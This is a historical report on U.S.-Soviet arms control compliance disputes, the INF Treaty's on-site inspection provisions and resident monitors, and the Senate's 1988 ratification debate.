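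Independent scientists examined samples and found them full of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues argued that the yellow spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate in swarms. Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the early findings of toxins. The bee explanation does not account for every illness refugees reported, and some officials continued to defend the charge, but the physical evidence was far too weak to justify the certainty the administration had expressed.

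The same finding also correctly accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive biological weapons program, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A reader in 1984 could not easily tell which of the two accusations to believe. The grades were also a poor guide, since the administration was more cautious about the radar accusation, which was correct, than about the yellow rain accusation, which probably wasn't.

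Better access might have helped more here than at Krasnoyarsk, because the Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections and analysts cannot tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant in satellite images. But the alleged attacks took place in war zones in other countries, so even a broad right to visit Soviet factories would not have resolved the allegations.

### Inspectors, penalties or no treaty

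Reagan concluded from the reports that better verification provisions and better drafting would help, and he wrote in his January 1984 message that his negotiators were working toward both. He also thought that agreement in Congress about the importance of compliance would strengthen them in the talks. His administration wanted inspectors, and an official list of suspected violations gave it a useful answer to anyone who found that demand excessive.

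Other conservatives used the same material to argue for weapons or against treaties. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* cited the January 1984 report while urging the United States to finish testing an anti-satellite weapon. Nine days after Reagan sent that report, James McClure, a Republican senator from Idaho, spoke on the same subject on the Senate floor, opening with the history of broken treaties (Congressional Record, *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, 1984). The reporting requirement gave senators like him a regular occasion to raise the issue and official findings to quote.

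Critics' best argument was that Washington did not act on its own findings. In December 1985 Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had made military gains by cheating. On the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*, the White House announced that it would keep observing SALT II. Reagan later gave up the SALT II limits, but by McClure's account this was the only compensating step any recent president had taken, and Democrats in Congress were trying to reverse it. Secretary of State George Shultz answered "We tell them that this is a violation" when a television interviewer asked what the government did about Krasnoyarsk.

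Ranger built his proposal on this complaint. He began with a 1961 warning by Fred Iklé, later a Pentagon official under Reagan, that democracies might find it hard to react to a violation they had detected. Ranger's best example was an Italian cruiser, the *Gorizia*, which put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar in 1936 after an explosion. British officials conducted an on-site inspection, measuring the ship and finding it at least 10 percent over the treaty limit. They considered protesting but dropped the matter because they wanted Italy to join a new naval treaty.

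His remedy for the INF Treaty had five parts:

- Washington would write down in advance what it understood the treaty to require and which Soviet acts it would count as violations.
- Congress would fund the weapons needed if Moscow complied, and others to answer a violation.
- Each stage of American missile reductions would depend on a finding that Moscow was complying. The president would have to certify this and two-thirds of the Senate would have to endorse it. Otherwise reductions would stop during an investigation.
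- A new Senate committee would monitor compliance.
- The government would argue out suspected violations in public as far as secrecy allowed, instead of leaving them to confidential talks in the Standing Consultative Commission.

He cited two precedents. Henry Jackson had secured safeguards in return for supporting the 1963 test ban, and a 1930s law had let Franklin Roosevelt order new battleships once another naval power began building them.

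The third part was the most drastic. Just over a third of the Senate could have stopped American reductions at every stage, so supporters would in effect have had to win the ratification vote repeatedly. It also depended on reliable findings. If the president or the Senate had relied on a charge as shaky as yellow rain, the United States would have suspended its side of a treaty that Moscow might have been keeping, and Moscow would probably have done the same in response. The INF Treaty went into force without any such automatic penalty.

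Ranger at least wanted to repair the treaty. McClure, whom he quotes, thought that without the will to respond "all the spy satellites and on-site inspections in the world will be meaningless". Another Republican senator, Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, argued in a book with Angelo Codevilla that presidents had no more will to enforce a new agreement than the old ones. Ranger also cited a CIA estimate that inspectors would bring only "very modest improvements" in counting mobile missiles. No inspection clause could satisfy someone who held all these views, because it could not supply the American resolve they thought was missing.

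The Krasnoyarsk case both supports and complicates this argument. The Soviet Union gave up the radar without Ranger's one-year ultimatum, under which Washington would have ended the ABM Treaty. In his 1991 *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, George H. W. Bush credited the American demand for strict adherence with doing some good. But the Soviet reversal took six years and a very different leadership, and a hawk in 1987 could not have counted on either.

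Ranger made no argument about sovereignty. He spoke when the treaty was almost complete, and he did not object to Soviet inspectors in the United States. His subject was enforcement, so his silence is only modest evidence that conservatives did not see inspectors' access as a sovereignty problem. He wanted American institutions to decide whether Moscow was complying, which any sovereigntist could support.

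### The duty to report today

Congress repealed the 1985 laws after the Cold War and replaced them in 1994 with a broader one. By April 15 each year the president must report on whether other countries, and the United States itself, keep their arms control commitments. If he misses the date, the director of national intelligence must send a separate assessment by June 15. Since 1999 the law has also required every significant compliance question to reappear each year until the government reports it resolved, so an accusation can stay on the public record for decades.

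The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses two categories that have replaced the old scale of "probable" and "likely". A "violation" is an act that the government has determined breaches a binding obligation. A "compliance concern" means that the government has reason for suspicion but the facts or the law remain uncertain. The department found Russia in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, with an offensive program that it believes Moscow inherited from the Soviet Union and never dismantled. It reported a compliance concern about China's military research on toxins and said it could not tell whether China had eliminated its earlier program. It found the United States in full compliance.

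The reports still attract complaints from both directions. Spring and Dodge called the 2012 edition an exercise in ambiguity in *Annual Compliance Report*, a Heritage paper published that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the 2020 edition for making accusations with little evidence. Even so, some findings have had large consequences, such as the 2014 determination that Russia had broken the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile. Dodge (2026) repeats Ranger's argument in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, arguing that the United States follows treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient.

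The newest dispute concerns China. According to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the April 2025 edition was still the latest in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused Beijing of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. The 2025 report had expressed concern about Chinese testing but had not mentioned this event. DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", a way of muffling explosions that critics of a test ban had warned about in 1959. Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026) reports that the head of the international test-ban monitoring organization said it had detected nothing matching a test that day. This does not refute DiNanno, since muffling is meant to keep seismometers from detecting a test, but outsiders cannot confirm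 his charge without access to the site or the American intelligence.

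## What inspections did the INF Treaty allow on American soil?

The INF Treaty banned every American and Soviet ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. To check compliance, Soviet inspectors could visit listed American sites at short notice, watch the destruction of American missiles and live outside a rocket plant in Utah. These rights were much narrower than those Washington had proposed in March 1987, mainly because American agencies and allies had scaled back the proposal.

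The treaty grew out of a dispute over the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 American cruise missiles in Europe, while offering to negotiate limits. Reagan proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up all such missiles. Moscow refused, left the talks in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived, and returned in March 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986 the two governments agreed that each could keep missiles carrying 100 warheads, none of them in Europe. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* records that Moscow also accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle.

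### Inspection on demand

On March 12, 1987, American negotiators in Geneva proposed rules for inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that inspectors from either side could visit a suspect facility at short notice, and the host could not refuse. About 200 more inspectors from each side would permanently monitor six to 14 sites where the other side made, stored, maintained or deployed the missiles.

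An administration official told the newspaper that the Soviets could, in principle, demand to see CIA headquarters. He did not expect them to, because the United States would then demand to see KGB headquarters, and he thought Moscow had more to lose. Dale Bumpers, a Democratic senator from Arkansas, said Congress would have to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter private American plants, though Pentagon officials doubted that one was needed.

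The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) describes the American position that spring as mandatory inspection, up to a quota, of any facility that either government owned or operated and where the missiles might be. That covered a vast number of places but not every private building in the country, so people exaggerate slightly when they remember the proposal as "anywhere, anytime".

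Moscow presented its own draft treaty on April 27. The draft included most of the American measures in some form but left out visits to suspect sites and checks on the initial declarations. It also went further than the American proposal in some respects and would have given Soviet inspectors access to American bases in other countries, including countries that had never hosted the missiles, and to private plants working for the government. The American agency complained that Soviet officials boasted in public of a right to inspect any American base or factory but in Geneva could not explain key parts of their plan.

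### Washington narrows its own proposal

On July 22, 1987, Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all the missiles under negotiation worldwide, including those carrying the last 100 warheads. That made it likely that there would be a treaty and that Soviet inspectors would come to the United States. In August, Reagan approved a much smaller inspection plan, which dropped the demand for permanent inspectors at Soviet missile plants and sharply limited short-notice visits to suspect sites.

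The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* gives the fullest contemporary account of why the United States sought to limit on-site inspections. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted to bar them wherever inspectors might see sensitive intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their own sensitive bases. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*, Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, said that the prospect of Soviet inspectors walking through American production plants was dividing the intelligence agencies and troubling some allies.

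Officials also told the newspaper, as a second and less important reason, that the worldwide ban made cheating harder. This reason had merit. If each side could keep some missiles, it could also keep the factories, repair shops and test flights that went with them, and an inspector who found a missile would have to work out whether it was legal. Under a complete ban, a single missile in the wrong place after the deadline would prove a violation.

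In March 1988, while the Senate was considering the treaty, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained to Claiborne Pell, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, why it did not allow inspections "anywhere, anytime." Because any inspection right would be reciprocal, the government had weighed the value of visiting suspect Soviet sites against the drawbacks of letting Soviet inspectors into "sensitive facilities or privately owned property" in the United States. It concluded that a more limited right served American interests better. This was the administration's case for its own decision, but it agrees with what officials had told reporters in August 1987.

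These objections were about secrecy. The intelligence agencies wanted to protect particular places but accepted Soviet visits to missile bases, which anyone opposed on principle to foreign officials on American soil would have had to reject. The concern about private property is the closest thing in the record to a constitutional worry, since it leads to the Fourth Amendment argument that critics later made against the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither the agency nor the newspaper names a contractor that objected. The agency's paper uses the word "sovereignty" to refer to that of the allied countries where the American missiles stood.

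Conservatives complained that the new plan allowed too little inspection. Time called the plan Reagan's "retreat on verification" and noted that he needed to reassure his right-wing supporters. Within days, Dewey argued in his Heritage Foundation paper that the need for very strict verification was beyond debate, whatever people thought of the treaty's military effects.

Washington still demanded broad powers for inspectors once they reached a site. Soviet negotiators at first assumed that inspectors would count the missiles their hosts showed them. The Americans wanted inspectors to look inside any structure or container large enough to hide a missile. They also wanted inspectors to arrive within a few hours of naming a site, whereas Moscow wanted time to prepare. The Soviets gave way on both points.

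### Five kinds of inspection

The treaty text, which the Reagan Library (1987) reproduces with its inspection protocol, provides for five main kinds of inspection.

| Type | Purpose | Notice before landing | Time on site | Largest team | Number allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the first declarations of missiles and equipment | 16 hours | 24 hours | 10 | All listed sites except production plants, 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect |
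| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | 72 hours | As long as the work took | 20 | All eliminations |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site had stopped all work on the missiles | 16 hours | 24 hours | 10 | One per site, within 60 days of its closing date |
| Quota | Look for missiles at current and former sites | 16 hours | 24 hours | 10 | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
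| Portal monitoring | Check what left a missile factory | None (permanent) | Up to 13 years | 30 | One plant in each country at the start |

The host could agree to extend a 24-hour visit by up to eight hours. Annual quotas allowed each side a total of 185 inspections over 13 years, but neither side could use more than half of a year's quota in any one allied country.

The treaty gave both sides equal inspection rights, but those rights covered far more Soviet sites than American ones. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) is the official history, written by a historian on the staff of the American inspection agency. It reports that in the first round the United States could inspect 130 Soviet sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, while the Soviet Union could inspect 31 American sites. Some of those 31 were American bases in Britain, West Germany,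 Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands.

Moscow had accepted something similar on a far smaller scale in September 1986. The Stockholm Document, an agreement among 35 countries, let four-person teams inspect large military exercises, and the host country could not refuse. Harahan counts five inspections under it in 1987. In the first full year of the INF Treaty, the two sides had the right to carry out more than 340.

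### One quota inspection, hour by hour

The protocol sets a time limit for nearly every step. In this example, a Soviet team visiting an American missile depot moves as fast as the rules allow, while its American hosts take all the time they are permitted. All times are Washington time.

- **Monday, 8 a.m.** Moscow sends notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a direct communications link between the two governments. The notice gives the point of entry, the expected arrival time, the names of the inspectors and crew, and the time when the team leader will name the site. It does not give the site. Washington acknowledges the notice by 9 a.m.
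- **Tuesday, midnight.** The plane lands, 16 hours after the notice. American escorts meet it and examine the team's equipment in front of the inspectors. They can impound anything that has no use for the inspection.
- **Tuesday, 4 a.m.** The team leader names the site and gives its coordinates. He must wait at least four hours after landing, and he can wait up to 24.
- **Tuesday, 5 a.m.** The depot stops the removal of any missile, missile stage, launcher or support equipment that the treaty covers.
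- **Tuesday, 1 p.m.** The Americans deliver the team to the depot, nine hours after learning its destination.
- **Tuesday, 2 p.m.** The safety briefing ends and the inspection begins.
- **Wednesday, 2 p.m.** The inspection ends, unless the escorts agree to more time.
- **Wednesday, 4 p.m.** The team leader hands over a written report in English and Russian.
- **Wednesday, 6 p.m.** The two sides finish the paperwork, and the leader and one of the escorts sign the report. The team returns to its point of entry and must leave the country within 24 hours.

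The hosts had 20 hours' warning that inspectors were coming, but only one hour after learning which site in which they could still remove treaty equipment from it. Inspectors had to enter the country at the point nearest their target, and the treaty gave the United States only two entry points, Washington and San Francisco, so American officials could rule out much of the country once they knew which one Moscow had chosen.

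At the depot, the escorts gave the team leader a diagram and a count of the treaty items present. The inspectors could split into groups of two or more, patrol the perimeter, stand at the exits and look into any vehicle able to carry a missile. They brought tape measures, scales, radiation detectors and an instant camera, but an American escort took the photographs at their request, and each side kept a print. At a former missile site, the hosts also did the measuring.

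The inspectors' report had to be factual. It listed the type of inspection, the site, the items seen and the measurements taken, and the hosts could add written comments. If an inspector could not identify an object even after the escorts' explanation, the report noted the question. The inspectors' governments, not the inspectors, later decided whether the host had complied.

A Soviet officer quoted by Harahan, in a passage available from the Federation of American Scientists, described Moscow's inspectors as mostly senior missile-force officers with long service, along with some younger translators. Their average age was a little over 40. They were as well qualified to notice things unrelated to the treaty as they were to recognize a missile, so the protocol let American escorts decide where they went outside the inspection itself.

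### The resident inspectors in Utah and Votkinsk

By the autumn of 1987, American negotiators thought they no longer needed permanent inspectors at factories. They changed their minds in October, when the Soviets disclosed that the first stage of the SS-25, a long-range missile the new treaty did not restrict, looked like that of the banned SS-20, although the two stages were not interchangeable. Soviet workers assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, west of the Ural Mountains, where they had also assembled the SS-20. An inspector might not be able to tell by looking whether a crate from the plant held a legal missile or a banned one.

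The Soviets therefore revived the American idea and offered a permanent watch at Votkinsk. In return, the United States admitted Soviet inspectors to Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, a rocket motor factory that had made stages for the Pershing II. The two sites were not equally useful for verification. The treaty allowed portal monitoring at a plant that assembled missiles resembling the banned ones. A country without such a plant, as was the case for the United States, had to open a former production plant instead. The Soviets could use Magna to check that Hercules was not shipping new Pershing stages, but the main purpose of the arrangement was to give Moscow an equivalent right.

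The resident inspectors worked outside the plant's fence. The host had to send all large vehicles through one gate, with no more than one road and one railway line. It could have up to two other exits, which the inspectors monitored with sensors. Beside the plant, the visiting side could put up a storehouse and three small buildings for offices and data, the three totaling no more than 150 square meters. The inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle that came out, and they ignored those too small or too light to hold an intermediate-range ballistic missile or its longest stage. The host had to declare any larger load in advance. If the host said the load was not a missile, the inspectors could look inside. If it was a missile in a canister, they could weigh, measure and X-ray the canister, and eight times a year they could have one opened to measure the stages inside.

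The right to take X-rays caused one of the treaty's sharpest disputes. To prove that a canister did not contain a banned SS-20, Moscow had to let Americans look inside an SS-25, a modern weapon that it was still deploying. The two governments signed a statement on procedures at Votkinsk in December 1988. But when the American X-ray machine, CargoScan, was ready in early 1990, Soviet officials objected that the two sides had not yet agreed on all the rules for operating it, and they sent several missiles out of the plant without a scan. Washington protested that the treaty already gave it the right to scan them. Within weeks the two sides agreed on operating rules and scanning began. Gorbachev's government had by then accepted more inspection than any Soviet government before it, but it still resisted when an instrument might reveal a missile's design.

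A strict sovereigntist might have disliked the legal status of the inspectors in Utah. Like diplomats, they had immunity from American criminal courts, and American police could not enter their living quarters without permission. But the United States could reject any name on the Soviet list of resident inspectors, and Moscow had to remove from the country any inspector who broke the rules. The inspectors had to obey American law and stay out of the country's internal affairs. They could travel for leisure up to 50 kilometers from the plant, but only with their escorts' permission.

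Up to 30 inspectors at a time served at each plant, and relations between visitors and hosts became friendly. In The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, George Connell, a Marine colonel who was one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, spoke of his respect for the Soviet officers he worked with. The newspaper also reports marriages. The Soviet Defense Ministry had hired young women with language degrees to work at Votkinsk, and most of the American inspectors were men.

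### What inspectors could not see

Inspectors had no right to examine a warhead. Each country removed and kept a missile's nuclear device and guidance system before destroying the missile. Soviet negotiators had wanted the American warheads eliminated too, but Washington replied that this would be hard to verify. The nuclear material therefore remained available for other weapons. When inspectors came across a missile covered by the treaty at a base, they could view and measure it only from the outside.

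Inspectors could enter only sites that the two governments had listed. The list covered every base, depot and plant connected with the missiles, with a diagram of each site's boundaries, and inspectors had to stay within them. Missile production plants were listed but closed to ordinary visits, so even at Magna and Votkinsk the inspectors saw only what came out. The treaty also exempted test sites for research rockets.

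Size was the third limit. If a building or container was too small to hold a missile, stage or launcher covered by the treaty, an inspector could measure the outside but could not look inside. The threshold depended on the host country's weapons, so at an American base a Soviet inspector was looking for spaces that could hold an American cruise missile or a Pershing stage. Filing cabinets, computers and most electronic equipment were out of bounds.

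These rules worked because a missile is large, rigid and hard to disguise. The administration admitted that they also left an obvious gap. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* asks whether the treaty guaranteed that the Soviets could not hide a missile somewhere on their territory, and answers "No". Inspectors could confirm that the declared missiles were gone and that none had returned to the declared sites. Elsewhere, the United States still depended on satellites and other intelligence. The treaty helped a little by requiring Moscow, up to six times a year, to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles into the open for American satellites to see. This requirement lasted three years at most.

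### Inspectors without an international agency

Under the treaty, each country sent its own citizens as inspectors, and no international body took part in the inspections. On January 15, 1988, Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create the On-Site Inspection Agency, which inspected Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors at American ones. Early estimates were that this would require up to 400 people and cost more than $120 million a year. The agency's first director was Roland Lajoie, an army general who spoke Russian and had served as an attaché in Moscow.

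The agency's senior appointments reflected the bargaining of the previous summer. Lajoie had three deputies, and according to Harahan, the director of the FBI chose the one responsible for counterintelligence. The FBI, one of the agencies that had wanted to keep Soviet inspectors away from sensitive places, now had a say in how the government received them.

The two governments dealt with disputes in a Special Verification Commission, which met whenever either of them asked. It could reach agreements but not overrule a party or impose a penalty. Much of its work was technical. A later U.S. State Department summary counts 26 meetings in 13 years and 16 amendments to the memorandum that set out inspection procedures in detail. Either country could also leave the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty describes this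 as a right each party has "in exercising its national sovereignty".

The treaty limited American control over entry to certain places, because the United States could not refuse a properly notified inspection, but it gave no foreign or international body authority over American policy. The United States had chosen those places itself, knew in advance who might come, and gained the same inspection rights in return.

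The allies' position was more awkward, since Soviet inspectors would be visiting their territory under a treaty they had not signed. The United States therefore sought their consent, and on December 11, 1987, it signed an agreement with the five countries that allowed Soviet inspections on their soil under the treaty's rules. The Dutch government published the agreement in Tractatenblad (1988), its official treaty series. Each country also exchanged notes with Moscow. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency described these arrangements as preserving the allies' sovereignty, which suggests that officials thought consent was enough to protect it.

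### What the inspectors counted

The treaty took effect on June 1, 1988, and inspections began 30 days later. Soviet inspectors watched the first destruction of an American missile, a Pershing IA, on September 8 at an army ammunition plant near Marshall, Texas. Americans had begun watching the destruction of Soviet missiles in August. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie recalled that the Soviets gave his team complete access during its preliminary inspection at the Kapustin Yar test range that month.

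Workers burned or blew up the solid-fuel missiles and cut up the cruise missiles. The Soviets could also destroy up to 100 of their missiles by launching them. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States had eliminated 846, or 2,692 in total. The Soviets gave up more than twice as many because they had built more. The figures come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), which also gives the number of visits up to June 1994.

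| Type of visit | Soviet and Russian visits to American sites | American visits to Soviet and former Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | 117 |
| Elimination | 109 | 137 |
| Close-out | 27 | 100 |
| Quota | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 275 | 459 |

The table leaves out portal monitoring because the agency did not explain how it counted visits by inspectors who were permanently present. Elsewhere in the same report, the agency gives slightly lower totals, 270 and 452. It also does not separate visits to the United States from visits to American bases in Europe, so 275 overstates how often Soviet inspectors came to American soil.

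By June 1994 the treaty had allowed each side 105 quota inspections, and each had used all of them. Both kept inspecting even though the last missiles had been gone for three years and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

The INF Treaty banned the missiles indefinitely but allowed inspections only during the three years in which the two governments destroyed them and for ten years afterwards. Those inspection rights expired in 2001. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START I until that treaty expired in December 2009. When Washington accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014, neither side had had the right to inspect under it since 2001.

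## How did the INF Treaty win 93 votes in the Senate?

The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 on May 27, 1988, and 42 of its 46 Republicans voted yes. Conservatives had attacked the treaty for four months, mainly over Soviet cheating and the defense of Europe. None of their main amendments would have kept Soviet inspectors out of the United States. The closest vote came in a dispute between the Senate and the White House over whether a later president could reinterpret the treaty.

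### The administration's case

Even supporters had expected more opposition. When Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, Senate vote-counters privately predicted 12 to 18 votes against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ratification Prospects for Pact Appear Good*. Republican presidential candidates Jack Kemp, Pat Robertson, Alexander Haig and Pete du Pont opposed it. Vice President George Bush supported it, but his main rival, Senate Republican leader Bob Dole, had not yet committed himself. Some conservatives suspected that Reagan had negotiated from weakness after the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran.

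Hearings opened on January 25, 1988. Secretary of State George Shultz told the Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty had "the most stringent and comprehensive scheme of verification in the history of arms control", as the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Opens Drive for Arms Pact Approval* reported. That was true but easy to achieve, since the SALT agreements had provided for no inspectors. Shultz also argued that the terms favored the West because the deployed missiles Moscow would scrap could carry four times as many warheads as the American ones and included weapons that could hit NATO's ports and airfields. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the treaty "militarily sufficient and also adequately verifiable", although the administration had rejected "adequate" verification, the Carter-era standard, as too weak.

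Supporters also answered the fear of hidden missiles. Without test flights, they argued, a concealed missile would degrade seriously within three years and be useless within ten, and the United States would easily detect any tests. A Senate speech against the treaty, preserved in the CIA's *Messages from the President* (1988), quoted this argument and attacked it as an excuse for "a decade of our own vulnerability". The speaker wanted to rename the verification clause "the trust clause". Both sides had a point, since a hidden force would not last but could still exist for years.

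In his message sending the treaty to the Senate, Reagan assured senators that the rules for short-notice inspections would also protect sensitive American and allied sites (Federation of American Scientists, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*).

Orrin Hatch of Utah and Pete Wilson of California, both leading conservatives, had announced in December that they would vote yes because they considered the treaty a major breakthrough in arms control and in relations with Moscow. Hatch's support matters because the Soviet inspectors were going to live in his state. Dole promised to help steer the treaty through, but he wanted the Senate to declare that a Soviet violation would justify American withdrawal, and to demand that the United States suspend its obligations or respond proportionately if one occurred.

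### What the critics objected to

Jesse Helms led the opposition. At the January hearings he produced a 179-page document listing the treaty's flaws and called the agreement "an engraved invitation to cheat". His main evidence was Moscow's declaration of 650 SS-20 missiles, which he thought "absurdly low". American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about how many Moscow had built. The Soviets eventually destroyed 654, close to the declared number, but they may have had others that they never declared.

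When the full Senate took up the treaty on May 17, Helms argued that the Soviets could also defeat its purpose while complying with it. He pointed out that Moscow could move the nuclear devices it kept from its SS-20s to the SS-25, which could hit the same targets (Congressional Record, 1988). The United States could reuse its own warheads too. Supporters did not claim that the treaty greatly reduced nuclear arsenals. Claiborne Pell, the committee's Democratic chairman, said in the same debate that it removed only about 5 percent of deployed nuclear weapons and that its importance was mainly political.

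Some senators worried about NATO because Soviet-bloc armies outnumbered Western ones and the missiles helped make up the difference. Ernest Hollings, a conservative Democrat from South Carolina, objected that the treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. American negotiators had accepted this because inspectors would have trouble telling the two kinds apart and Moscow had insisted. Larry Pressler, a Republican from South Dakota, wanted the treaty to wait until the president certified that the two alliances' conventional forces were equal. The worry extended beyond the right. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, used his hearings to press NATO to strengthen its conventional forces.

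Critics also revived the old complaint that treaties lull democracies. The speaker who discussed the "trust clause" complained of a willingness to ignore Soviet conduct and focus on the "mythology" of *perestroika*, Gorbachev's reform program. The speaker cited Afghanistan, Eastern Europe and the killing of an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson.

Sovereignty hardly came up. Helms opened the floor fight by challenging the Soviet side's legal authority. He claimed that the treaty was invalid because Gorbachev had signed it as head of the Communist Party, which was not a government office. Dan Quayle, a Republican from Indiana, was expected to propose a reservation that the verification rules should set no precedent. That could have appealed equally to senators who found the inspections too intrusive and to those who thought them too weak for a larger treaty.

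Helms complained that the treaty allowed too little access. If Americans wanted to look for the missing SS-20s, he said, "the treaty forbids it". Any remedy would probably have opened more American sites to Soviet inspectors too. Somebody may well have complained about Soviet officers on American bases during the debate, but Helms did not make American sovereignty a main line of attack, even though he was willing to try an argument about Gorbachev's job title. This gives some support to the view that sovereigntists did not see reciprocal inspection between two states as a threat to sovereignty.

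The official history on the Federation of American Scientists site says that Congress, senior officials and the press all wanted to know whether the Hercules plant, a private site, was ready for the inspectors. Shortly before they arrived, Roland Lajoie, the head of the On-Site Inspection Agency, assured local reporters that American escorts would make sure the visitors did what they had to, "but no more". Time had found people in Magna, where the plant was located, "unfazed".

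### The five who voted no

The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 17 votes to 2 on March 30. Helms and Pressler voted against it. Helms had more than 30 changes in mind. When asked how long he would keep offering them, he replied, "How long is a piece of string?", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Approves INF Treaty, 17-2*.

His best hope was a "killer amendment", a change that a simple majority of senators could adopt but Moscow or Reagan would refuse. The final opponents were Helms, Hollings and three Republicans: Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire, Steve Symms of Idaho and Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming. The table, based on the roll-call database Voteview (1988) and newspaper reports, lists their main proposals. Tabling a proposal kills it without a direct vote on its merits.

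| Senator | Proposal | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helms | Rule the treaty invalid because no Soviet government official had signed it | Tabled 91–6 | Voteview |
| Helms | Delay ratification until the president certified the Soviet SS-20 figures | Tabled 81–13 | Voteview |
| Helms | Allow withdrawal if either side gave false information | Rejected 89–9 | Voteview |
| Symms | Wait until the president certified Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty | Tabled 85–11 | Voteview |
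| Symms | The same, for the 1963 test ban | Tabled 87–10 | Voteview |
| Symms | The same, for the bans on biological and chemical warfare | Tabled 86–11 | Voteview |
| Symms | The same, for SALT II | Tabled 89–8 | Voteview |
| Humphrey | Wait until NATO had supplies for 15 days of conventional defense | Tabled 73–8 | Voteview |
| Humphrey | Wait for a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons | Tabled 81–5 | Voteview |
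| Wallop | Ban any new missile stage that resembled a banned missile's | Tabled 68–26 | Voteview |
| Wallop | Make any Soviet violation grounds for withdrawal | Rejected 66–30 | Los Angeles Times |
| Hollings | Exempt cruise missiles with conventional warheads | Rejected 69–28 | Los Angeles Times |

Helms and Hollings explained their objections themselves. For the other three, the best guide is the amendments they proposed. Symms wanted the Soviet Union to keep its old promises before the United States accepted a new one. Humphrey was concerned about Europe's defenses and the long-range missiles the treaty didn't cover. Wallop, who had written that presidents lacked the will to enforce treaties, tried to add a penalty for cheating to this one. His proposal on missile stages was aimed at a real weakness, the SS-25's resemblance to the SS-20, which had led to the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk.

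None of the ten attempts to change the treaty's text won more than 26 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. On May 25, the day of the last attempt, Helms said, "I would admit that I am licked." Two days later he made a final proposal, that American troops leave Europe once the treaty was ratified, and the Senate rejected it by voice vote.

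Several doubters voted for the treaty, including Pressler and James McClure. Pressler had opposed it in committee and had just lost, 86 to 10, an amendment on Soviet human rights. McClure had said that inspections would be meaningless if America lacked the will to respond to violations. On May 17 he told the Senate that many people across the country wanted Reagan to go to his Moscow summit "armed with that signed treaty". Both men put aside public objections, but these were about conventional forces and enforcement, so neither is an example of a senator who dropped a sovereignty objection to foreign inspectors.

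### Who decides what a treaty means?

The fiercest argument arose from the ABM Treaty. Reagan wanted to test new missile defenses under his Strategic Defense Initiative, known as "Star Wars", and his administration announced that the treaty, properly read, allowed more testing than the Senate had believed when it approved it. Democrats asked why the Senate should question officials about a treaty if a president could later reinterpret it.

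Before the INF hearings began, *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* (Ericson, 1988), a Heritage Foundation paper, set out a conservative legal view that the president must respect the Senate's interpretation of a treaty if the Senate states it unmistakably when it consents, but may otherwise interpret the treaty as he sees fit. On that view, senators would have to write down their understanding of every clause that might matter later. Pell gave this as a reason for a single general condition, which would save the Senate from considering countless specific ones.

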